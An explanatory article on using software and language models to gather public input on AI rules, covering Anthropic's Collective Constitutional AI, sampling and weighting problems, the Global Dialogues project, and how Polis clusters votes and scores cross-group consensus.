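# AI-mediated deliberation on how AI is governed

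## What AI-mediated deliberation is and why it was tried on AI rules

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that drew broad agreement.

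The exercise was an early case of AI-mediated deliberation, a process in which software collects, sorts or merges participants' views and returns the result to them or to a decision-maker. The software can be fairly simple. Polis, the open-source platform that Anthropic used, groups people by how they vote, without having to interpret their statements. Newer systems use large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read, summarise and write prose. Since 2023, AI companies, governments and civic groups have used both kinds of tool to ask the public how AI should behave and how the law should treat it.

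### Deliberation, polling and voting

Deliberation gives people a chance to revise their views before a vote or an opinion poll counts them. In *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011), the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin defined it as weighing reasons together, under good conditions, about what should be done. By good conditions he meant decent information and a balanced discussion with people who take part conscientiously. He complains that ordinary polls pick up impressions formed from headlines, or opinions that respondents make up on the spot. He doesn't blame the respondents, because a person with one vote in millions has little reason to study a policy question.

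AI rules were an extreme case of this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the Anthropic exercise, cites a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. A poll on chatbot rules that spring would have reached many people who had never heard of the best-known chatbot.

In Fishkin's own method, the Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample, then invite the respondents for a weekend and pay their expenses and a fee. An advisory committee of rival stakeholders checks the briefing materials for balance. Participants talk in groups of about fifteen under trained moderators, question competing experts and politicians, and then answer the original questionnaire again in confidence. By Fishkin's own count, more than two-thirds of the opinion items changed significantly across all the Deliberative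 Polls up to 2011. These changes suggest that the initial opinions were weakly held, but they don't prove that the later ones were better.

The people in that room form a mini-public, a small group chosen to mirror a population and convened to consider a public question. One kind, the Deliberative Poll, usually has around 500 participants, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. Another, the citizens' assembly, produces recommendations and typically has 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Organisers usually fill mini-publics by sortition, a lottery balanced by age, gender, region and similar traits. The lottery also prevents an organised group from volunteering its way into the sample.

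Moderators of a Deliberative Poll do not seek consensus. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his colleagues found that jury-like groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein suggested that this happens because people adjust to what others in the room think and because the arguments they hear mostly favour one side. Fishkin addresses the first cause with confidential questionnaires and the second with balanced briefings. Many AI-mediated tools do look for agreement, so the same concern applies to them. Someone typing alone probably feels less pressure to conform, but the arguments they see still depend on which statements the software shows them.

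### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin holds that democratic institutions face a forced choice among three goods, a problem that later writers call his trilemma. Political equality means that each person's views count the same. Participation means that large numbers of citizens act to influence policy. Deliberation is the weighing of reasons described above. Institutions tend to manage two and give up the third, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, match a type of process to each failure:

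- A large-scale vote lets everyone in and counts them equally, but it doesn't require anyone to talk the question through.
- An open online forum can host mass discussion, but access is unequal and organised interests can take it over. Fishkin's example of such capture is the Citizen's Briefing Book, an online consultation from Barack Obama's presidential transition. In the middle of two wars and an economic crisis, consultations of this self-selected kind gave top priority to legalising marijuana and online gambling.
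- A Deliberative Poll gives a few hundred people an equal voice and time to think, and leaves out everyone else.

Some processes achieve fewer than two of the three. Regulators in many places must invite public comments on proposed rules. Enríquez and colleagues describe the result as mass input with little exchange, in which people state their views without responding to each other and agencies struggle to find the useful comments among many near-duplicates.

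Fishkin bases the trilemma on the typical patterns in which the three principles conflict, and he calls positions that aim at more than two of them utopian or vacuous. But the principles are not incompatible by definition, since a country in which everybody deliberated as equals would satisfy all three. The obstacle is that this would take the time of millions of citizens, as well as the moderators, venues, staff and readers that a serious discussion needs. Software can reduce the second requirement much more easily than the first, which limits what anyone should expect from it, even if every tool works as intended.

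### What a language model adds

Tools such as Polis and its commercial counterpart Remesh reached large numbers of people by simplifying what participants say. Participants submit short statements and react to other people's, mostly by voting, and statistics on the votes show which views go together. Huang and colleagues place Polis between social choice theory, in which preferences are added up by formula, and deliberative theory, which emphasizes discussion in which people weigh arguments. Polis borrows from both because participants write the statements that others vote on.

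Voting platforms such as Polis lose detail. Suppose a participant thinks a chatbot should give medical advice only to someone who can't reach a doctor, and only with a warning attached. On Polis, that view has to become a line that strangers can agree or disagree with, which leaves out most of the reasons behind it. Tessler and colleagues make this criticism of the voting platforms. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article about the Collective Intelligence Project on OpenAI's forum, calls the trade-off between nuance and scale a classic problem of the field and says language models may ease it.

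Language models may ease it because they can process free text in bulk. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours just to read 10,000 comments of 100 words each. A large enough team could read and summarise them, but a model can do it for the price of the computation. Enríquez and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. They suggest using models to prompt participants to reflect, condense thousands of contributions, and moderate tens of thousands of people at the same time. Their position paper argues for such systems but doesn't evaluate one.

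*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports pilot experiments in which Anthropic's Claude helped run Polis conversations and summarise the results. Talk to the City applies a language model to large sets of comments. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind research system, writes a statement that a whole group might endorse. It does this in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

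The first of two objections concerns accuracy. Enríquez and colleagues concede that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries the models write. Leaving unusual comments out of a summary defeats much of the purpose of asking people for their views. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a chapter on scaling up deliberation with AI, also warns that language models amplify whatever patterns are frequent in their data and present associations as established facts.

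The second objection is that reading comments is not deliberation. If a model condenses 10,000 comments for an official, participation has grown, but none of the commenters has had to consider anyone else's view. Enríquez and colleagues agree, arguing that deliberation is slow by nature and that AI should make information easier to reach without trying to speed up the thinking. Much therefore depends on whether participants see the summary and can respond to it. Several processes called deliberation are closer to very good surveys.

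### Two kinds of AI rules

The phrase "AI rules" covers both the rules a company writes for its own model and public law and policy on AI. Company rules cover questions such as whether a chatbot may criticise a politician, offer emotional support or give legal advice. Anthropic keeps such rules in a constitution, a written list of principles that it uses in training. Legislatures and regulators make public law and policy, which bind companies.

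Rules for how a model behaves and national AI laws differ most in how easily anyone can test them. A company can train one version of a model on the public's rules and another on its own, then compare how they behave, as Anthropic did. Nobody can apply two versions of a national AI law to the same country and compare the results. OpenAI gave ease of testing as its reason for limiting its first public-input programme to model behaviour. In its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the company said it wanted to run side-by-side tests of modified models. It acknowledged that the programme left out many other AI questions, such as economic impact and who shares in the benefits, and described the work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

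Members of the public don't sort their concerns this way. One participant in the Anthropic exercise proposed keeping AI away from people with a criminal record. A parliament could debate that proposal, but it would be of no use in a list of principles for choosing between a chatbot's answers. The organisers removed the statement, along with others that were technically infeasible or dealt with a product's capabilities.

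The evidence is uneven as a result. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that large institutions already used deliberative technology to guide their own decisions, while its use to steer AI systems was only beginning. The experiments that followed with AI companies mostly concern chatbot behaviour, which is easy to measure. The Habermas Machine has been tested unusually carefully for its ability to find agreement, but its participants discussed public questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, not rules for AI. Its results therefore support public input on AI law only by analogy.

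### Why companies and governments asked the public

Anthropic said it tried AI-mediated deliberation because it was uncomfortable with its developers' "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values. Its employees had written the constitution that the model relied on. OpenAI gave a similar reason in May 2023 when it announced ten grants of $100,000, arguing that no individual, company or country should dictate how AI handles contested questions. There was also outside pressure to involve the public. In 2022 the White House had published its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included public input among its principles. Andresen reports that the Collective Intelligence Project was arguing that the technology was moving faster than democratic structures could handle and that profit was a poor stand-in for human values.

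Companies also had commercial reasons to consult. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) calls public anxiety about AI a commercial risk and a threat to adoption, and recommends consultation partly because it should reduce that anxiety. Kris Rose works at IBM and earlier helped Meta build its deliberation programme with Stanford. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave up control in 2023. OpenAI said its experiments would not be binding for the time being, and it listed "participation washing", or consultation for show, among the ways such a process can fail. Companies can run the same exercise out of sincere interest or for public relations, so what they do with the results is a better test than what they promised when they announced it.

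Governments have a different problem. Many people want them to act but don't trust them to do it well. Rose cites polling in which nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, with little agreement on who should write it. He points to the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California as attempts to turn that concern into policy. The European Commission has set up a centre on participatory and deliberative democracy, though its remit is wider than AI. Supporters hope that consulting people will restore their trust, and Rose offers Taiwan as evidence. Audrey Tang, its former digital minister, says a programme of digital tools and changes in how officials communicated raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Tang ran the programme, and a comparison over six years can't separate its effect from other changes in Taiwan.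 Some advocates also hope deliberation will make policymaking faster. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2026 that governments have historically struggled to keep policy in step with technology.

### The five stages

Huang and colleagues divide their own method into choosing participants, eliciting input, transforming it and training a model. With small changes the same division fits public policy as well as chatbots, and gives five stages:

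1. Recruiting people. Organisers decide which population matters and how to draw from it, by lottery, through a survey firm or by open invitation.
2. Eliciting views. Participants vote, write or talk. The organisers choose the question and often supply seed statements, which they place in the discussion before the first participant arrives.
3. Mapping or merging views. Software or staff group similar opinions, look for points that divide or unite people, and condense the material.
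4. Drafting a text. A person or a model turns the result into sentences that a group can endorse or a developer can use.
5. Connecting the text to a decision. Somebody with the power to act on it adopts it, edits it or leaves it in a drawer.

Errors at one stage carry into later ones, so even skillful merging at the third stage can't correct a bias introduced at the first. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the teams OpenAI funded found that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went with greater support for how AI models behave.

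The table shows which of the five stages each of the main tools and experiments covers. A dash means the organisers must handle that stage by other means.

| | Recruiting | Eliciting | Mapping or merging | Drafting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | – | Votes on short statements | Groups people who vote alike | – | – |
| Talk to the City | – | – | Summarises comments | – | – |
| Habermas Machine | – | – | Predicts how each member would rank drafts | Writes and revises a group statement | – |
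| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults, through a survey firm | Polis | Scores agreement across opinion groups | Staff reword statements as principles | Trains an experimental model |
| OpenAI grants | At least 500 people required per team | Varies: chatbots, video, voting tokens | Varies by team | Some teams draft policy clauses | Not binding |

The dashes cluster as they do because the first three rows are tools and the last two are whole exercises. The last column is still the weakest. Anthropic's exercise produced a working model, but only a small one trained for research, and the OpenAI grants did not bind anyone.

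## Who takes part and whom they represent

Before recruiting anyone, organisers have to decide which population participants should represent. Anthropic chose American adults, although Claude has users in many other countries. In a worldwide exercise, organisers also have to decide how much weight each country gets. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, counts every person equally but accepts that this is a value judgement. A survey on AI governance could reasonably give more weight to countries with more AI capability or regulatory influence, but that would favour countries that already have the most say over AI.

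### Open invitations, paid panels and lotteries

The cheapest way to recruit is an open invitation, where organisers publish a link and let anyone join, though moderation may be expensive. An open invitation misses people who never hear of it or don't have time to take part. Tessler and colleagues note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate public consultations, even structured ones like citizens' assemblies. The wording of the invitation can also keep people out. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes iDem, an EU-funded project to make deliberation accessible to migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and judged that 92% to 96% of the sentences needed simplifying.

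An open consultation can show that a view or a problem exists. If twelve nurses describe the same fault in a hospital chatbot, somebody should look into it, however they came to take part. But the consultation can't show what share of all nurses have met the fault, because its percentages describe only the participants.

Experiments with AI companies usually recruit participants from paid online panels. The organisers pay a research firm that keeps a pool of people who answer questions for money. The firm quickly fills quotas from the pool until the sample matches the census on a few traits. For a German experiment described below, the polling company Ipsos collected 1,850 interviews in eight days. The sample came within about two percentage points of the official statistics on nearly every category of age, gender, region and education.

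Panels miss people who wouldn't or couldn't sign up. *Towards the study of world misinformation*, an article in a Harvard journal, notes that people with little income or education are especially scarce on online research platforms. In poorer countries, many of the most disadvantaged have no internet access or can't read well enough to take part. Quotas therefore support the claim that a panel resembles the population on the traits they cover, but strictly speaking they don't support the usual margin of error, which assumes random selection.

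A lottery comes closest to random selection. Organisers typically invite people at addresses or phone numbers picked by chance, then draw again from those who accept, to balance the final group. This is the most expensive method per person, because many invitations get no reply and organisers have to pay for participants' travel, fees and support. Some also pay to remove obstacles to taking part. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, selects its national survey panel at random and gives a tablet and an internet connection to members without internet at home.

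A lottery misses the people who decline. The second draw, among those who accept, restores balance only on the traits the organisers chose. The lottery still stops organised groups from filling the assembly with their supporters, but a small assembly measures public opinion only roughly. With 100 members, a vote of 60 to 40 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, before accounting for refusals. A Deliberative Poll with 500 participants has a margin of a little over 4 points. The case for a small assembly rests mainly on the quality of its reasoning.

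### When a balanced sample isn't enough

People often call a whole exercise representative when they mean only that the sample was. The word can apply to three different things:

- The sample is representative if the participants resemble the population, at least on the traits that bear on the question.
- The votes are representative if the participants who voted on each statement resemble the population too.
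- The final text is representative if it gives the participants' views the weight that the organisers promised, which is usually in proportion to how many people hold them.

A representative sample can still produce lopsided votes. If 20 enthusiasts in a perfectly representative sample of 100 vote 100 times each and the other 80 people vote ten times each, the enthusiasts cast 2,000 of the 2,800 votes, or 71%. In the Anthropic exercise, participants cast about 38 votes each on average, far fewer than the number of statements submitted, so not everyone voted on every statement. Software can reduce this imbalance by calculating agreement separately for each statement, so that a prolific voter counts only once on each. But the people who voted on a statement may still be mostly enthusiasts, especially if it was submitted late, after casual participants had left.

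A group statement can represent participants' views out of proportion even when the sample and the voting are sound. The Habermas Machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. Tessler and colleagues report that after participants criticised those drafts, the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. This may be a good thing, since a group statement that ignores its critics has little value, but checking how participants were chosen and how their votes were counted would not reveal the imbalance.

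### What weighting can repair

When a sample has too few people from a group, the standard remedy is to give each of them more weight. For example, a sample of 1,000 adults might include only 50 people over 65 (5%) in a country where over-65s make up 20% of adults. Each older respondent then gets a weight of 20/5 = 4, and each of the 950 younger ones gets 80/95, or about 0.84. If 30% of the older respondents and 60% of the younger ones would let a chatbot give medical advice, the raw result is 58.5% in favour and the weighted result is 54%. The weighted figure is right for the country if the respondents in each age group answered as that whole age group would.

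The correction has a price, because a fifth of the result now depends on 50 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance of an estimate. To calculate it, square each group's share of the population, divide by its share of the sample, and add up the results:

0.20²/0.05 + 0.80²/0.95 = 0.80 + 0.67 = 1.47

Dividing 1,000 by 1.47 gives an effective sample of about 680, which means the weighted survey is about as precise as a random sample of 680 people with the right age mix. Weighting raises the margin of error from about 3.1 points to 3.8.

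Hadfield points out that recruiting too few people from a group reduces the effective sample far more than recruiting too many. If over-65s made up 35% of the sample, 15 points too many, the effective sample would be about 910. If they made up only 2.5%, it would fall to about 440. An organiser who has to guess how many hard-to-reach people to recruit should therefore err towards too many.

The mix of participants affects agreement across groups much less than it affects whether a statement wins a majority. If 80% of older people and 85% of younger people accept a statement, overall acceptance lies between 80% and 85% whatever the proportion of each group. A process that looks for statements every group accepts can therefore use an unrepresentative sample, as long as it includes enough people from each group to measure their views.

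Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample entirely, and it can also mislead about groups that are present. The 50 over-65s in the example belong to an online panel, so they are probably more at ease with technology than other people their age. If 30% of them like the idea of medical advice from a chatbot but only 10% of over-65s who stay offline do, a weight of 4 counts each of these unrepresentative panelists four times. Weighting assumes that, within each age group, the people who answered think like the people who didn't, and this assumption can't be tested using the sample alone.

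Organisers of a deliberation can give more weight to the votes of an underrepresented group, but this doesn't supply the arguments its missing members would have made. If only 50 older people take part, the other participants hear only the objections those 50 raise.

### The people whom AI puts off

Using AI to run the discussion may itself change who takes part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in February 2025 with 1,850 German adults from the Ipsos panel. They wrote short descriptions of twelve jobs in a deliberation, such as selecting a balanced group of participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each respondent read six descriptions drawn at random. In three of these, also chosen at random, AI did the job, and in the other three people did it. After each description, respondents rated on a seven-point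 scale how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also answered five questions about its quality, including whether they would trust the process and whether people like them would find it hard to be heard.

The descriptions otherwise hardly differed, so the gap in ratings measures the effect of putting AI in charge of the job. Interest was 0.30 points lower for the AI versions (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. The effect is small, since interest averaged 3.95 with a standard deviation of nearly 2 points.

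The penalty varied by task. Respondents particularly disliked AI summarising content, highlighting and structuring arguments, and aggregating opinions, the tasks researchers most want to give it. They didn't mind AI checking facts, although language models are known to make factual errors. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not plan this breakdown before collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than the overall penalty.

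Attitudes to AI largely determined who was less interested in an AI-run session than in a human-run one. This gap in interest grew by 0.13 points for each step up a seven-point scale of how risky respondents thought AI was. By that estimate, an otherwise average person at the top of the scale would be about 0.6 points less interested in the AI-run session, while somebody at the bottom would slightly prefer it. The gap was smaller among people who used AI more, and among those who thought an AI could have a sense of humour or a conscience. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

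Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also write that people who see great benefits in AI were more interested in the AI version than in the human one, but their estimate doesn't quite support this. Each step up the benefits scale shrinks the penalty for the AI version by 0.07 points, so a person at the top of the scale, and average otherwise, would still be slightly less interested in the AI version.

Suppose that half the population is wary of AI and half isn't, and that 8% of the wary accept an invitation, against 10% of the others. The wary then make up 44% of the participants. If 30% of the wary and 70% of the others favour some use of AI, true support is 50%, but the sample shows 52%. This bias is modest, but it would grow if the gap in acceptance rates were wider. Quotas on age, gender, region and education wouldn't remove it, because wariness in this example doesn't depend on those traits. A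 shortage of people who distrust AI may do little harm in a consultation on bus routes, but it matters more for AI rules than for most subjects, because these are the people most likely to want strict rules.

The experiment measured interest in a hypothetical session, not actual attendance. All the respondents were German and had agreed to fill in surveys online, so the penalty may be larger among people who avoid online surveys. However, participants who used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience with AI might win people over. Both findings can be true, because people may like the tool once they have used it, while wary people who decline the invitation never try it.

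Organisers could deal with part of this by asking people how they feel about AI when recruiting them, and setting quotas for the answers. The quotas would need to be based on trustworthy figures, which now exist for many countries. Across 18 richer countries, a median of 40% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and 14% are more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026).

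### Global Dialogues and the problem of a worldwide sample

The main attempt to recruit participants from the whole world is Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project launched publicly in February 2025. About 1,000 people take part in each round, and rounds were held roughly every two months during 2025. Prolific, an online research company, recruits the participants, who discuss AI on Remesh. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes and invites AI companies, governments and researchers to add their own questions.

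*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), an account on Prolific's website, describes how Prolific recruits participants. Prolific groups countries into regions and allocates places in proportion to each region's share of the world's population, so Southeast Asia gets 8.5%. In regions with plenty of participants, it balances the sample by sex and country. Where people are harder to reach, places go to anyone from the region, first come, first served. Staff monitor the quotas, advertise again where a region lags and send reminders. Banks estimates that it takes one to two weeks to go from designing the questions to preliminary results, compared with three to six months for traditional global research, though Prolific sells this service and benefits from the comparison.

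If a regional quota is filled first come, first served, people from one country can crowd out people from neighbouring countries. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports on a 2026 Gallup poll in which 12% of people in Vietnam used AI daily, compared with 23% in the United States and a higher share in Singapore. A Southeast Asian quota filled with Singaporeans would meet its regional target but represent Southeast Asia poorly.

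The Collective Intelligence Project calls the dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Hadfield, a member of its own staff, tested the claim by comparing seven rounds with population figures from the United Nations and Pew. Hadfield divided the world's population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 in Kenya, and calculated the share of the sample that would have to move to another cell to match the population. The score is 1 minus that share, so a perfect match scores 1. In the example of the over-65s, 15% of the sample is in the wrong cell, so the score is 0.85.

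| Traits compared | Average score over seven rounds | Best possible with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | – |
| Continent | 0.83 | – |
| Country | 0.60 | – |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The dialogues include the right proportion of women and about the right proportion of people from each continent. They match the world's population much less well on finer traits. Hadfield attributes the poor score on urban and rural residence to an urban bias in online surveys.

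Hadfield also calculates how much weighting by country, gender and age would reduce precision. An average round has 1,075 respondents, but its effective sample after this weighting is 189, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The design effect explains a fall to about 350, and the rest comes from an adjustment for respondents whom the method can't match to a population cell. Weighting by country and by urban or rural home leaves an effective sample of 96 and a margin of about 10 points.

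Older worldwide surveys have the same problem. The World Values Survey interviews some 57,600 people per wave, with an average effective sample of about 5,700, but it covers fewer countries and scores only 0.20 on country, gender and age. Afrobarometer does well on both measures because it is meant to represent only the 39 African countries it covers.

Participants' familiarity with AI may be a bigger problem for Global Dialogues than the margin of error. Banks reports that about half of them use AI every day by choice. In the Gallup poll of 37 countries, a median of 57% of people had never tried AI. The two sources cover different countries and probably asked different questions, but timing doesn't explain the gap, because Gallup's poll is later and AI use has been growing. Pew found that a median of 28% of adults in middle-income countries had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with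 9% in high-income countries.

Over-representing daily AI users affects some results more than others. Among Americans in the Gallup poll, 68% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. A sample with 50% daily users instead of 23% would therefore put American worry at about 73% when the true figure was 75%, a small difference. The effect is probably larger for questions about trust in chatbots, since most people who use one every day have decided that it deserves some trust. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that over three rounds in 2025 "the global public" consistently said AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The project puts agreement at 58%. It would be safer to attribute that view to internet users in some sixty countries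 who are interested in AI.

Language narrows the group further. The organisers translate the questions into seven languages, using both software and people to check that the wording suits each culture, and Remesh translates participants' remarks as they type. This lets a Brazilian respond to an Indonesian in real time, which ordinary surveys can't do. But people who speak none of the seven languages must take part in a second language or stay away, and everyone else votes on machine translations of one another's remarks. Translation also doesn't ensure that people understand a question the same way. Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question about AI that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI differ so much.

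Other organisations have reached people who aren't online, though sometimes without a discussion. The United Nations Development Programme ran a survey on AI from November 2024 to January 2025, mostly by telephone, with about 1,000 people per country. UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* says that interviewers dialled random numbers in some cases and used quotas for age, gender and education. A phone call can reach a farmer without a computer, but the farmer doesn't hear what anybody else thinks. Missions Publiques, a French organisation, tried to keep the discussion in its dialogue on the internet and AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the case database Participedia, some countries met in person and others online. Participants watched the same kind of introductory video, translated into local languages, talked in groups, and then filled in individual questionnaires. Meeting in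 person gets round poor internet access, but organisers need a room and a moderator in every country, so a new round every two months seems impractical.

It is unclear how many people have taken part in Global Dialogues. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, counts over 10,000 participants in six dialogues, while the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts more than 6,000 in seven. Hadfield's round-by-round figures, the most detailed of the three, add up to 7,522 for seven rounds, the last with 1,022 people from 65 countries. The project publishes the dataset, so outsiders can check. For 2026 it planned to expand in the Global South and to follow the same people over time. Following the same people would show whether opinions change, but it wouldn't bring in anyone who has never been online.

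## How Polis finds statements that opposing groups share

Polis looks for statements that people on different sides of a disagreement support. Counting votes across the whole sample would favour the largest group, because if 60% of participants think alike, they can fill the top of the list with their own opinions. Polis relies on votes alone, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes. The tool's developers describe the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

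### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a prompt, such as "How should chatbots treat children?", and some seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations that each drew at least 100 people. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and organisers wrote a median of 23 seed statements.

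Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells can be empty, since a large conversation may have thousands of statements while most people vote on fewer than 100. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that statement received. If three people agreed with a statement and one disagreed, the average is 0.5, so Polis enters 0.5 for everyone who didn't vote on it. Polis leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

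Each participant is now a row of 128 numbers, too many to plot on a screen. Principal components analysis reduces the row to two numbers. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining difference. Suppose people who want chatbots to check a user's age also tend to want them to alert parents and refuse violent stories. One axis running from strict to permissive would then capture much of the disagreement, and each participant would have a position on it. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains that the axes don't represent any particular statement, so people have to interpret them.

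Participants with few votes land near the centre of this map, because their rows consist mostly of averages. Polis corrects for this by multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements they voted on). Somebody who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

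An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points on the map into opinion groups. It starts with a few centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. K-means requires the number of groups to be set in advance, so Polis tries every number from two to five and picks the one that best keeps members close to their own group and far from the others. To keep the display from changing constantly, Polis adopts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row.

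### The group-aware consensus score

For each statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

estimated agreement = (1 + members who agreed) / (2 + members who voted)

The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme figure. After a single agree vote, the estimate is 2/3, not 100%. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. Polis then multiplies the estimates:

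group-aware consensus = estimated agreement in group 1 × estimated agreement in group 2 × …

Take a conversation with one group of 60 people and another of 40, in which everyone votes on both of these statements:

| | Agree in group of 60 | Agree in group of 40 | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 54 (90%) | 8 (20%) | 62% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 36 (60%) | 24 (60%) | 60% | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

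A majority vote would rank A first, but B scores twice as high. The table uses the plain percentages. With the added 1 and 2, A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.36. Polis also reports the statements that set each group apart. It finds them by dividing estimated agreement inside the group by estimated agreement outside it, then adjusting for small numbers of votes. Members of the larger group are about four times as likely to agree with A as everyone else, so A would help describe that group.

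The score doesn't weight groups by size. If the groups had 95 and 5 members, the five could keep a statement from scoring well even if the other 95 supported it. This protects minorities, but it also gives a lot of power to a few people who vote together, including those who have organised to do so.

The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. Changing the number of groups can also change the ranking within one conversation. Suppose statement C has 90% support in one group and 50% in the other, while D has 70% in both. D ranks higher, with 0.49 to C's 0.45. If the algorithm then splits the first group into two halves that vote alike, C scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 and D scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so C ranks higher even though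 no votes have changed.

### Uber in Taiwan

Polis had its first large test in national policy in Taiwan in 2015. Volunteer programmers and activists had set up vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulations, after a protest movement the year before. They used Polis to ask whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan, and invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public, partly through Facebook advertisements. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted almost 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

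The participants split into groups for and against Uber. The group against it complained of unfair competition and risks to the public, while the group for it praised the service and considered it sufficiently regulated. Both groups wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance and the government to write fair regulations and improve taxis. Wording affected agreement, as people in the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve.

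The shared statements were about the conditions under which Uber might operate. A regulator could use them to draft rules that neither side would reject outright, even though they didn't settle which side was right about Uber itself.

vTaiwan did not rely on Polis alone. Its process continued with face-to-face meetings and then went to the government agencies responsible. Small and colleagues say that Polis helped to break political gridlock and led to national legislation. Polis later became part of Join, a successor platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed. But the paper doesn't trace any statement from the Uber conversation into a clause of law, and it can't show what regulators would have done without Polis.

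### How far the groups depend on the software

In the Uber conversation, the first axis of the map accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2%. Polis formed the groups from those two axes, so it ignored about 72% of the variation. Much of that was probably individual quirks, but some of it may have been real disagreement that cut across the pro-Uber and anti-Uber camps.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out weaknesses in Polis's methods. Principal components analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Grossi suggests considering newer algorithms that aim to represent every participant fairly.

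Polis updates its map as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous map, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. To test how stable the groups are, Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations from scratch, keeping Polis's other settings. The number of groups changed in 42 conversations, rising in 33 of them. Gelauff claims only that the same votes can support more than one grouping, not that the new groupings are better. Since the score depends on the number of groups, some lists of shared statements would probably change as well.

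Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they broadly agree, so the groups may barely differ. It reported exactly two groups in 75% of the conversations for which Gelauff had a figure, so a report that a public "split into two camps" is weak evidence of polarisation. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after a conversation closes. One sensible way to do this would be to score the statements with participants divided into two, three and four groups, and rely on those that rank high every time.

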